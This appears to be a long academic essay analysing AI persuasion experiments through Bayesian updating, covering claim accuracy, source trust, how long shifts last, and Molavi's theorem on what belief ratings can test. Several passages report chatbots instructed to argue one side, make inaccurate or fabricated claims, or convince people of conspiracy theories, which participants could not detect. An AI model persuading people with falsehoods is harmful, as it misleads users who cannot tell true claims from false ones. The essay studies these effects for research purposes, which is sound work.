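A model can give people more accurate claims even when a smaller share of its claims is accurate. When instructed to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which about 16 were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which fewer than eight were accurate. Participants therefore received at least twice as many accurate claims when the model was told to supply facts. Some of the extra persuasion under those instructions could have come from this additional accurate information.

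It also doesn't follow that falsehoods made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to supply facts. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive lies can be. A more informative result is that training open models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without a significant gain in persuasion. In the bunking experiments, by contrast, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less persuasive.

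The 2026 experiments provide the clearest evidence that people could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated about as strongly as accurate ones with both persuasion and participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. These results are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned individual claims to be true or false, but they are hard to explain if participants knew which claims to believe.

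They are easy to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Suppose that an accurate claim against the theory is 5 percent less likely to come up if the theory is true, and that an AI invents claims equally often either way. If a share $a$ of the AI's claims are accurate when the theory is false, each claim has a Bayes factor of

$$0.95a+(1-a)=1-0.05a.$$

A believer who thinks that 95 percent of the claims are accurate should multiply her odds by 0.9525 for each one. Twenty independent claims then lower her belief from 0.80 to 0.60. If she knew that only 62 percent were accurate, she should multiply by 0.969 instead, and her belief should fall only to 0.68. She applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, and the extra eight-point drop comes from overestimating the AI's accuracy. If she cannot identify the false claims, they will move her as far as the true ones.

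### How much does the source matter?

In Bayesian updating, trust in a source is part of the likelihood. A strong rebuttal is better evidence when it comes from someone who gives one only when it is warranted than when it comes from someone who can always produce one.

The believer from the earlier examples expects a strong rebuttal with probability 0.3 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false. Now suppose she thinks this is how the AI behaves only if it is honest, which she gives a probability of $r$. If it is dishonest, it will produce a strong rebuttal with probability 0.9 whether the theory is true or not. The Bayes factor of a strong rebuttal becomes

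$$\frac{0.3r+0.9(1-r)}{0.9}=1-\frac{2r}{3}.$$

Her belief falls to 0.571, as before, if she is certain that the AI is honest, but only to 0.727 if she thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect of trust by warning some participants about political bias before a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The milder warning was that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the opposing party. The stronger one added a picture of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, by 0.93 after the milder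 warning (23 percent less) and by 0.86 after the stronger one (28 percent less).

A loss of trust could have this effect on a Bayesian. In the example, lowering $r$ from 1 to 0.85 reduces the believer's drop by a little over a quarter. However, participants who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more with the AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this pattern best fits motivated reasoning, with the warning leading people to defend their party's side. But someone who suspects that a source is biased has good reason to question it more closely.

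Labeling the AI as human has had mixed results. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the researchers told some participants they would talk to an AI and others they would talk to an expert. All of them talked to GPT-4o, which wrote in either a neutral or a more human style. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Of the participants who were told they would talk to an expert, 45 percent later described their partner in terms that implied a person, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

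The researchers conclude that the message matters regardless of its source. The result does show that debunking does not depend on special trust in machines. But it could also have occurred if people trusted an AI and an expert about equally and relied on the source's authority under both labels.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference between AI and human labels. Their participants discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Relative to a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when the researchers called the chatbot an AI and by 13.8 points when they called it a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants also considered the supposed person more neutral. A Bayesian who thinks a source is more neutral should give its arguments more weight, so the larger shift makes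 sense. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. If doubters were also harder to persuade, excluding them would have made the human label look more effective than it was. The doubters had started with levels of belief similar to the other participants', but that doesn't show they would have responded similarly to the arguments.

In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, debunking worked "even for people who strongly distrust AI", according to a remark quoted in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). That would be reasonable if these people could judge some of the arguments for themselves. Someone who doubts a chatbot's word may still know, or later check, that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, which answers a common argument about the September 11 attacks. Comparing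 people by how much they trust AI or public institutions is less informative than the experiment with warnings, though. People with less trust probably also differ from others in their politics, their education and how firmly they hold their beliefs, so trust may not explain why the groups shift by different amounts, or by the same amount.

### Why denser messages fit several explanations

A link between information density and persuasion can arise for different reasons. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each move further after hearing thirty claims than after hearing ten. Ana has accurate expectations about the AI and learns twenty more facts. Ben also follows Bayes' rule, but he gives every claim too much weight because he thinks the AI is impartial and almost always right. Carla doesn't weigh the claims at all and is impressed by long lists.

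Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their 2026 results, which fit several explanations. Each additional claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is.

The sizes of the shifts are evidence against the simplest version of the information hypothesis, in which every claim is independent and equally strong. The restricted AI shifted agreement by about 10 points with 12 claims, and the unrestricted AI by about 14 with 37. If we treat agreement as a probability that starts at 0.50, the first shift takes it to about 0.60. At the same weight per claim, 37 claims should have taken it to 0.77, but it reached only about 0.64. The later claims may have overlapped with the earlier ones, in which case Ana would have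 been right to give them less weight. But people may also have skimmed the long replies, or the AI may have used its best arguments first.

The finding that people cannot identify inaccurate claims suggests that the typical participant is not like Ana. She might miss some false claims, but she would know roughly how often the AI makes them and would give its claims less weight when it makes more. The finding does not help us choose between Ben and Carla, because he trusts false claims as much as true ones and she adds both to her total. People's response to the warnings about political bias fits Ben better, because someone who only counted claims would have no reason to respond. But the warnings also made people argue more, and most of the persuasive effect remained.

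Even counting claims can be consistent with Bayes' rule. If a source reports every problem it finds with a theory, a long list is evidence that the theory has many problems, and someone who cannot judge the individual problems can still learn from their number. In these experiments, the number of claims depended heavily on the researchers' instructions and the limits they set for the AI, so it was much weaker evidence of whether the AI was right. A participant who took a long list as a sign of a strong case may have updated correctly given a mistaken belief about why the list was long.

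## What does it show that some shifts last and others fade?

A Bayesian's belief right after a conversation is her best forecast of what she will believe later. If she expected to drift back toward her old view, she would already have reason to move part of the way. Write $p_1$ for her belief just after the conversation and $p_2$ for her belief two months later. Then

$$E[p_2\mid p_1]=p_1.$$

Bayes plausibility also applies to the two months after the conversation. The believer whose credence falls from 0.80 to 0.571 after a strong rebuttal should expect it to be 0.571, on average, when researchers contact her again. She may learn something new by then, but she can't predict which way it will move her.

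A shift that lasts fits Bayes' rule, but a predictable return toward the old belief needs explaining. If the theory is false and the believer has correct expectations about the evidence, a return is even harder to explain, because what she learns in the meantime should lower her belief further on average.

### What the follow-ups found

In the first of their 2024 debunking experiments, Costello and colleagues measured participants' beliefs again ten days and two months after the conversation. In the original analysis, average belief differed from its level right after the conversation by 0.63 points at ten days and 0.03 points at two months, with a 95 percent interval of −2.24 to 2.31 for the two-month change. Any return toward the level before the conversation was therefore probably smaller than a seventh of the initial 16.8-point effect.

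Shifts in political attitudes have faded much more. In their 2025 experiments on British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up one month after people had talked to GPT-4o or read a 200-word message it had written. The effect of one conversation fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points, and that of a second conversation, on another issue, from 9.0 to 3.8. The effect of the message fell from 6.1 to 3.0.

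Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted participants after their 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders. Only 14 percent of the AI's effect on attitudes remained. They could detect no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports on a different kind of conversation, meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size two weeks later.

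| Experiment | Delay | Share of effect remaining | People in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking, 2024 | 10 days and 2 months | About 100% | 86% of participants |
| British policies, 2025, first conversation | 1 month | 36% | Those with both ratings |
| British policies, 2025, second conversation | 1 month | 42% | Those with both ratings |
| British policies, 2025, written message | 1 month | 50% | Those with both ratings |
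| British policies, 2026 | Later follow-up | 14% | Similar shares after AI and human persuaders |
| Intellectual humility, 2026 | 14 days | 102% | At least 346 of 400 |

A persuasion effect is the difference in agreement between the persuaded group and the control group, so it can shrink because persuaded people return to their old views or because the control group moves toward the persuaded group's views. The supplement to the 2025 experiments suggests the first explanation. Over the month, average agreement fell by about 5.5 points among people who had talked to GPT-4o and by 2.7 points among those who had read the message. These drops account for nearly all of the lost effect, so the control group must have moved very little.

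An effect may also have faded even if a study found no significant fading. In the experiment on intellectual humility, the estimated change in the effect was almost exactly zero, but its confidence interval includes a loss of nearly half the effect.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 60 people talked to a model programmed to favor deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules and duties. Their deontological leaning weakened significantly between the conversation and the follow-up (p = 0.017), though it stayed above its starting level. Among 64 people who talked to a model favoring utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their consequences, the change was not significant (p = 0.116). The paper suggests that persistence may depend on the moral principle, but a gap this size between p-values from two small groups is weak evidence that the groups differed.

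### Why would a shift fade?

Forgetting is one obvious reason a shift might fade. A Bayesian's belief today is her best forecast of her belief tomorrow only if she will still know what she knows now. If she forgets the whole conversation, she'll return to 0.80, whether or not she heard a strong rebuttal. This is still consistent with Bayes plausibility, which requires only that her belief average 0.80 over the outcomes she thought possible beforehand. But anyone who knows that she heard a strong rebuttal can predict that her belief will rise, because she will have lost that evidence, which is different from weighing it badly.

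Participants who forget the arguments may still keep their new belief, because people often remember a conclusion long after they have forgotten the reasons for it. A participant may remember that the theory failed without remembering why it did.

New information could also restore her belief if it is one-sided and she doesn't allow for that. Suppose she leaves the conversation at 0.60 and goes back to a forum where people post only material that supports the theory. If she thinks they post whatever they find, she might give each item a Bayes factor of 1.5. Two items would then raise her odds from 1.5 to about 3.4, a belief of 0.77, and undo most of the conversation's effect. If she had known how the forum selects its material, she would have stayed at 0.60.

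In political persuasion experiments, the AI argues only one side. A participant who treated its facts as a fair sample of the evidence would move too far during the conversation, then move back when she heard the other side. This could help explain why shifts in policy attitudes faded while disbelief in conspiracy theories lasted. News coverage regularly includes good arguments against a policy, but few that the moon landing was faked. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their participants, questions and how closely the AI engaged with each person's reasons.

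A shift may also fade because it was partly politeness. Someone who lowered her rating because she had just conceded a point to the AI has less reason to do so in a survey weeks later. The shift in the debunking study lasted two months, which is some evidence against a large demand effect, although participants still knew which researchers were asking. Politeness wearing off could explain part of the fading in the policy experiments, but the follow-ups provide no way to distinguish this from participants losing the new belief.

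Conversation may also have a short-lived advantage over reading. GPT-4o's conversations were initially 2.9 points more persuasive than its own written message, but the difference had almost disappeared a month later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes the same pattern in education. An AI dialogue initially corrected people's misconceptions better than a textbook did. After two months the gap had narrowed, though both groups were still doing better than a control group.

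The paper offers two explanations. A conversation may make a correction feel clear and easy to follow without making people think it through, so the extra persuasion soon disappears. Or the effect of any single lesson may decay, whatever its format. If the first explanation is right, it would be evidence of a real error, because a Bayesian should not change her belief just because an explanation is pleasant to read.

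The British data are too imprecise to distinguish between them. If both effects had halved after a month, the conversation's effect would still have been about 1.4 points larger than the written message's. The observed gap was smaller, but the estimate for the written message is uncertain by about 1.5 points in either direction.

### Noise makes individual changes reverse

Even if nobody's belief moves back toward its starting point, regression to the mean will make some participants' changes seem to reverse. Suppose everyone in a group starts at 80 and truly ends up at 60, but each person's rating after the conversation is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. Half report 50 and half report 70. At the follow-up, with fresh errors, both halves average 60. The people who seemed to drop 30 points now seem to have regained 10, while those who seemed to drop only 10 seem to have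 dropped 10 more.

An extreme case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that nobody's belief changes at all, and that the errors in three successive ratings, $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$, are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Then the covariance between one apparent change and the next is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e_1-e_0,\;e_2-e_1)=-\sigma^2,$$

while the variance of the first change is $2\sigma^2$. Dividing one by the other gives −1/2, so on average half of every apparent change reverses by the next rating.

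This makes it risky to follow up only the people whose ratings moved most, or to test whether each person's later change runs opposite to her earlier one. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the second test is probably a good way to detect people who overreact to news and then correct themselves, but noisy ratings produce much the same pattern.

Comparing group averages avoids the problem. In the example, the group averages 60 both right after the conversation and at the follow-up, because the errors cancel each time. The shares in the table compare such averages, so random error in individual ratings can make the shares less precise but should not make a shift appear to fade.

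### What can make a shift look durable?

An average can overstate how much of a shift lasts if the people who return to their old beliefs also skip the follow-up. In the debunking study, 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect was still 12.7 points (95 percent interval 9.5 to 15.9). This assumption is close to a worst case, so dropout can't explain most of the lasting effect.

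In the 2025 policy experiments, the comparison includes only people with both ratings, so a change in who was answering did not cause the fading. These people initially shifted about as much as everyone who talked to GPT-4o in that study, who shifted 8.4 points on average. The people who never came back were not measured again, so they may have kept less of their shift.

Participants may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. This is plausible after ten days, especially for round numbers such as 50 or 100. After two months and many other online surveys, few of them probably remembered the exact number. They may have remembered that they had changed their minds, but in that case the new belief had probably lasted.

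### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test tracks a person's beliefs over time and compares how much they move with how much more certain she becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty at belief $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so if she keeps changing her mind, she should on average be getting closer to certainty.

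The proof needs only a little algebra. For a single step from $p$ to $p'$, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big]=(2p-1)(p-p').$$

Before the step, $2p-1$ is fixed, and the expected value of $p-p'$ is zero because beliefs form a martingale. The expected difference is therefore zero at every step, and so is the expected total. A positive difference is called excess movement.

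Suppose someone's belief falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If it later returns to 0.80, her movement is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and her uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end. If it stays at 0.60, her movement is only 0.04, but her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24.

| Path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
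| 0.80, 0.571 (strong rebuttal) | 0.052 | −0.085 | 0.137 |
| 0.80, 0.966 (no strong rebuttal) | 0.027 | 0.127 | −0.099 |

The person whose belief returns has less excess movement than the person whose belief stays down, because the formula gives a positive result when beliefs move toward 0.5, which is different from moving back to where they started. A debunking effect that lasted would therefore score worse on this test than one that faded, even though Bayes' rule predicts that the effect will last after the conversation.

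The equality holds only on average, so paths with as little movement as these can't show on their own whether someone updated as a Bayesian. A single path can still fail the test if its total movement is large enough. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts with a correct prior of 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above 5.

The last two rows show the believer from the earlier examples, who expects a strong rebuttal with probability 0.42. Her movement and her fall in uncertainty differ on each path, but both average 0.038 when the paths are weighted by the probabilities she assigns them.

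That average depends on her prior being right. If the theory is false, she hears a strong rebuttal 90 percent of the time, and her excess movement averages 0.113. She would fail the test even though she applied Bayes' rule perfectly, with accurate likelihoods. Augenblick and Rabin state that they assume a prior equal to the objective probability. Someone who starts from a different prior and updates correctly will drift toward that probability.

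Their forecasters gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and the forecasters' confidence had a fair chance of being justified. Participants in the debunking studies started out overconfident, so excess movement in their ratings would not show that they had handled the AI's arguments badly.

With only one rating before the conversation and one after, the test also adds little to a comparison of means. The formula multiplies each person's drop by $2p-1$, which gives more weight to people who started further from 50. For someone who starts at 50, the result is zero however much her belief changes. In the bunking experiments, where average belief started at 55, the test would miss almost all of the change in belief.

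Augenblick and Rabin show that random error in the ratings also adds to the expected excess, by $2\sigma^2$ per change if the error has variance $\sigma^2$. They find this bias small for realistic errors in long series of forecasts. But if a participant's ratings are typically off by 10 points, the bias is 0.02 per change, more than half of the 0.038 that the believer's single conversation should produce.

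### Durable false beliefs

A shift can last even if it is toward something false. Participants in the debunking experiments believed their theories before any researcher asked about them. Bayes' rule doesn't make false beliefs fade on their own, so a Bayesian can keep one indefinitely if she never meets evidence against it.

Nobody knows how long a belief created by an AI's false claims would last if nobody corrected it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the first three bunking experiments, reports that everyone in the bunking groups received the correction in the same session. This was responsible, but it meant that researchers could not measure the uncorrected belief later.

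How long a shift lasts also doesn't show whether people trusted the AI too much. Ana, who knows how reliable the AI is, and Ben, who thinks it is almost always right, would both keep their new beliefs for two months if they learned nothing more. Ben would change his mind only if he found out that some of the claims were false, or that the AI had been told which side to take.

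## Could any result of these experiments prove that users are not Bayesian?

Almost no pattern of ratings before and after a conversation could prove that users are not Bayesian, unless researchers also know what participants expected the AI to say. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi 2024), a later version of *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, works out exactly how little such ratings can show. It considers an ideal case in which a researcher can measure people's beliefs without error, everyone starts from the same prior and updates in the same way, and there are enough people to show how often each posterior occurs. The researcher still does not know what people expected to hear.

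By Molavi's theorem, any pattern of posteriors about a true-or-false claim fits Bayes' rule if the prior lies strictly between 0 and 1. The only exception is a person who was certain and then changed her mind. This condition, called absolute continuity, requires that whatever the prior rules out completely must stay ruled out. It excludes more when the possible answers have no upper limit, such as a death toll, because the posteriors then cannot give vastly more weight to extreme answers than the prior did. But in nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion, researchers ask about a single statement.

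### How to make any pattern Bayesian

In Molavi's example, a person starts at 0.5 and her belief always rises. It goes to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 the rest of the time. This looks like a plain violation, since she could have raised her belief before hearing anything. To rescue her, Molavi adds a third signal that she thinks possible but that never occurs. These expectations, for instance, would do:

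| Signal | How often she expects it | How often it occurs | Her posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Her expected posterior is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.5, the same as her prior. She updates correctly every time, and the researcher never sees signal C.

The proof does the same for any pattern. For each observed posterior, Molavi supposes that the person thought two signals were possible. One leads to that posterior, and the other moves her the opposite way by just enough for the two to average out to her prior. In reality, only the first arrives. This fails for someone whose prior is 1, because if one signal takes her down to 0.6, the other would have to take her above 1.

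Molavi shows that even if the researcher assumes people's priors about the claim are accurate, any pattern in their beliefs can still be explained by mistaken expectations about signals. This remains true if the researcher follows their beliefs over more periods, or observes some of the signals when people may have received others. Researchers who study AI persuasion have full transcripts, but a transcript doesn't show how likely the participant thought each message would be if her theory were true, or what else the message brought to mind.

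### How surprised would a Bayesian have to be?

The theorem allows people to have any expectations, however odd, but a given shift in belief limits what those expectations could have been. Suppose that everyone in a debunking study lowers their probability that a theory is true from 0.80 to 0.60. Let $q$ be the probability that a participant gave in advance to hearing a rebuttal that would lower hers to 0.60. After hearing it, she would give the theory a 0.4 chance of being false, so her prior probability that she hears it and the theory is false is $0.4q$. That cannot exceed 0.2, her prior probability that the theory is false, so $q$ is at most 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

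By the same argument, if her belief moves from $p$ to $r$, then

$$q\le\frac{1-p}{1-r}\ \text{ for a fall},\qquad q\le\frac{p}{r}\ \text{ for a rise}.$$

In Molavi's proof, the same quantity is the weight on the signal that actually arrives.

Participants end up at different posteriors, but a version of the limit also holds for their average. According to *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), beliefs fit Bayes' rule if the prior contains "a grain of the average posterior", meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other belief. The formulas above give the largest weight the average posterior can have in that mixture. If average belief falls from 0.80 to 0.60, at least one kind of message must have turned up at least twice as often as a Bayesian participant expected.

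The next table applies the limit to average ratings from the experiments, treating each group as one person and each rating as a probability.

| Conversation | Average belief | Greatest probability she could have given it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical debunking | 0.80 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Debunking antisemitic theories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.823 to 0.674 | 0.54 |
| Debunking, GPT-4o without safeguards | 0.55 to 0.429 | 0.79 |
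| Bunking, GPT-4o without safeguards | 0.55 to 0.686 | 0.80 |

None of these requires much surprise. The limits are generous, though, because a participant could reach them only if the conversation she didn't have would have made her certain in the other direction. If a poor performance by the AI would have raised the believer from 0.823 to only 0.90, she can have given the rebuttal a probability of at most (0.90 − 0.823)/(0.90 − 0.674), or 0.34. She then expected the AI to do badly about two times out of three. That is reasonable, because someone who is 82 percent sure of a theory should expect most attempts to refute it to go badly.

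A believer in a false theory can lose confidence in it without having misjudged the AI, as in the earlier example of a uniform fall from 0.80 to 0.65. She may be surprised only because she was wrong about the theory.

Increases in belief in a false theory are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. If a conversation multiplies a Bayesian user's odds on a false theory by $k$, she must have thought that the chance of hearing such a convincing case if the theory were false was at most $1/k$. For the average shift after bunking, $k$ is 1.79, so she must have thought there was at most a 56 percent chance that the AI could argue this well for something untrue. This is plausible for a user who has never watched a chatbot defend a falsehood.

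It is much harder to believe that the participant whose rating for a theory about aircraft trails went from 49 to 99 was Bayesian. That change multiplies the odds by about 103, so a Bayesian must have thought there was less than a 1 percent chance of hearing such a good case if the theory were false. The rating then fell to 10 after the correction. A Bayesian who was 99 percent sure of the theory could have given at most a 0.01/0.90, or 1.1 percent, chance to hearing a correction that convincing. Perhaps the participant thought an AI would almost never make things up. Overreaction seems at least as likely an explanation, but one striking pair of ratings could also come from careless use of the slider.

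Surprise should also wear off. Someone surprised by a first conversation should expect more of the AI in a second, and so move less. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British policy, however, a second conversation on another issue moved people about as much as the first. This counts a little against the idea that people simply underestimate AI, although agreement with a policy isn't a probability and one conversation is not much experience.

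All of these limits assume that the participant had some probability in mind for what she was about to hear. But a believer may never have considered whether a particular engineering report existed until the AI cited it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends Bayes' rule to such cases. If nothing the person had considered settles whether the new evidence would appear, she has no expectation to limit. The only remaining requirement is absolute continuity, which she can violate, again, only by changing her mind after being certain.

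### Leaving a rating of 100

Since Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1, a participant who rates her theory 100 and then gives it a lower rating has broken the rule, if 100 means certainty. (If she hears something she had considered impossible, Bayes' rule gives no answer at all, because it would require dividing by zero. Molavi sets this case aside by requiring Bayesians to give some probability to every signal that occurs.)

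Some people who rate their belief at 100 later lower it. On the DebunkBot site, Dollman found changes ranging from −100 to +100, so at least one user went from 100 to 0 and at least one from 0 to 100. Dollman doesn't report how many users left 100. For the 2024 experiments, the corrected archive by Costello and colleagues contains individual participants' ratings in its 2,094 screened records, so anyone can count how many left 100. The archive's description doesn't include a total.

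Even a large total would prove little, because an answer of 100 on a survey rarely means certainty. Dollman suspects that people who report 0 or 100 either don't understand what certainty means or are trolling, and groups all ratings from 85 upward as "definitely true". How much rounding it would take to make a participant's answers consistent with Bayesian updating depends on how far her belief falls. This table shows the limit for someone who reports 100 and then drops to a true belief of 0.60.

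| Her actual belief when she reports 100 | Greatest probability she could have given to ending at 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0.0125 |
| 0.95 | 0.125 |
| 0.85 | 0.375 |

The drop is still remarkable if people round to the nearest whole number, but it becomes fairly ordinary if they say 100 when they mean a probability of 0.85 or 0.95.

Coarse rounding of this kind is plausible. Agranov and Detkova's participants went from claiming certainty to reporting 63 percent, on average, after one contradicting signal. A Bayesian who ended at 63 percent would have started at 76 percent if the signal was 65 percent accurate, or at 94 percent if it was 90 percent accurate.

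So the only test that Molavi's theorem allows is nearly useless in a survey. It would work only if participants understood that choosing 100 meant no evidence could ever change their minds, and few people who understood that would choose 100.

### When researchers know the possible signals

Economists who run laboratory experiments have a similar problem. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) point out that such an experiment always tests a theory of behavior together with the subjects' own ideas about how the experiment works. If those ideas can be anything, Bayes' rule is consistent with any behavior. But the rule becomes testable if the experiment restricts what subjects can reasonably think might happen, for example by producing the information in front of them.

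The resulting condition, as Noor and Yang (2026) summarize it in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, is that the prior must lie among the posteriors. For a claim that is either true or false, this means that if anyone's belief moves, some people's must rise and others' must fall. Molavi traces the difference between the two results to a single assumption in Shmaya and Yariv, that people consider possible exactly those signals that can occur. This assumption rules out signal C in the example above.

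With each stronger assumption about expectations, more patterns count as violations.

| What people expect | Condition | All fall from 0.80 to 0.60 | 99 fall to 0.60, one rises to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least the signals that occur | Nobody leaves 0 or 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Only the signals that occur | The prior lies among the posteriors | Fails | Passes |
| Each signal as often as it occurs | The average posterior equals the prior | Fails | Fails |

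The middle condition is still weak. In the last column, a Bayesian must have thought she had a two-thirds chance of being the person whose belief rose, even though only one person's in 100 did. The DebunkBot data would also meet this condition if users had started from similar beliefs, since some became more certain and others less certain.

A free conversation breaks the assumption that people consider a signal possible only if it can occur. A believer in a false theory might think that the AI could admit she is right, or produce a document in her favor that she had never seen, but an AI instructed to debunk the theory will do neither. A researcher can show subjects a list of every possible signal when the signals are balls drawn from an urn, but nobody can write such a list for a conversation, and no two participants receive the same messages. Participants in these studies also start from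 different priors, whereas the condition applies to people who share one.

Experiments that choose the AI's side at random come closer to meeting the assumption, because the AI does support the theory in one arm. The person in the earlier example starts at 0.55 and moves to 0.686 after bunking or 0.429 after debunking. She satisfies Bayes plausibility if she expects the AI to support the theory with probability 0.47, which is close to the true probability of 0.5. The bunking experiments therefore pass this test with only a small error in her expectation, even though people who knew that the side was random should not have moved in this way.

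### Older versions of the puzzle

Political scientists faced this problem before chatbots existed. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) starts with a persuader who always wants the same response and can say anything without penalty. No message can persuade a Bayesian listener who understands this, because the persuader would send any message that worked regardless of the facts, and the listener would therefore learn nothing from it.

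An AI instructed to argue one side is close to that persuader. Little reviews several ways persuasion can still happen, and the most relevant to AI is that listeners can check some of what they hear. But these explain why particular messages succeed. Under all of them, a persuader still cannot move a Bayesian's belief in a chosen direction on average, which is why Little finds partisan television puzzling. Studies of Fox News consistently find that watching it makes viewers more conservative, and such channels seem to shift average beliefs over long periods.

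Little's simple explanation is that viewers don't fully adjust for a channel's bias. They may either weigh evidence badly or apply Bayes' rule correctly to a mistaken idea of how the channel picks its stories. Molavi's theorem implies that researchers cannot tell which from records of the viewers' beliefs alone. Researchers face the same problem with participants who mistook an AI advocate for a neutral source.

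Weak persuasion has had competing explanations too. In *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, Broockman and Kalla ask why election campaigns so often fail to change minds. Voters might stay loyal to their party whatever they hear, or they might update roughly as Bayesians and already know a lot. The researchers tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election and favored the second explanation, because how much people changed their minds depended on how well they knew the candidate. They could distinguish the two explanations only because they had a prediction about when people would change their minds as well as a measure of how much they did.

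Researchers also have to decide what counts as a belief, which leaves more room for interpretation. In a dissertation on Bayesian updating in politics, Bullock (2007) treated attitudes as probability distributions, so that someone who comes to like John McCain less has lowered her probability for some hypothesis about him. On that view, Bayes' rule covers ratings of candidates as well as factual claims, but a researcher has to guess both which hypothesis each voter had in mind and what the voter expected to hear.

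The best-known precedent concerns overconfidence. Most people rate themselves as better than average at easy tasks, and psychologists long took this as proof of bias. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) argued that rational Bayesians could give the same answers. Suppose that half of 100 drivers are good and never have accidents, while each bad driver has a 40 percent chance of an accident in the first year. No driver knows which kind she is at first. After a year, 80 drivers have had no accident, and each correctly gives herself a 50/80, or 62.5 percent, chance of being good. So 80 percent of drivers correctly think they are probably in the better half. The other 20 percent know they are bad, so the average belief is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.5, which matches the actual share of good drivers.

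The case for rationality is stronger for the drivers than for users of AI, because the drivers' expectations are correct. If the average posterior differs from the prior, as it does in Molavi's example, people can be Bayesian only if signals arrive at a different rate from the one they expected.

### Does a theory that fits everything explain anything?

A skeptic could reply that this makes the Bayesian account worthless. If we can call any shift rational by inventing a suitable expectation, we learn nothing about how users think by calling them Bayesian. We would be explaining the person who went from 49 to 99 by assuming she had whatever expectations would produce that shift.

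The objection is right about explanations that researchers make up after seeing the data. But Molavi's theorem is about what ratings can test, and is not offered as a theory of how people think. It shows that ratings alone cannot refute Bayesian updating, and that earlier tests worked only because they added limits on which expectations are reasonable. Researchers can defend or attack such limits on their merits. It is reasonable to insist that someone who watches balls come out of an urn expects roughly the right frequencies, but less reasonable to insist that someone talking to GPT-4 Turbo for the first time knows how often it can produce a strong rebuttal. Molavi also notes that the result no longer holds if researchers can find out what people expect.

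Noor and Yang instead ask anyone who explains behavior by mistaken expectations to say why people would hold them and what else would follow. Their own explanation is distrust. A person thinks that a signal probably comes from the source that researchers described, but might come from another. If this is right, rare signals should make her more suspicious than common ones, which researchers can check.

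Their example is a text message asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both requests have a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of need, so a recipient who starts with a 0.5 belief that the sender is in need, and trusts the sender completely, should move to 0.667 either way. If there is a 1 percent chance that the sender is a scammer, who always asks for money, the family member's request still raises the recipient's belief to 0.663, but the acquaintance's raises it only to 0.502.

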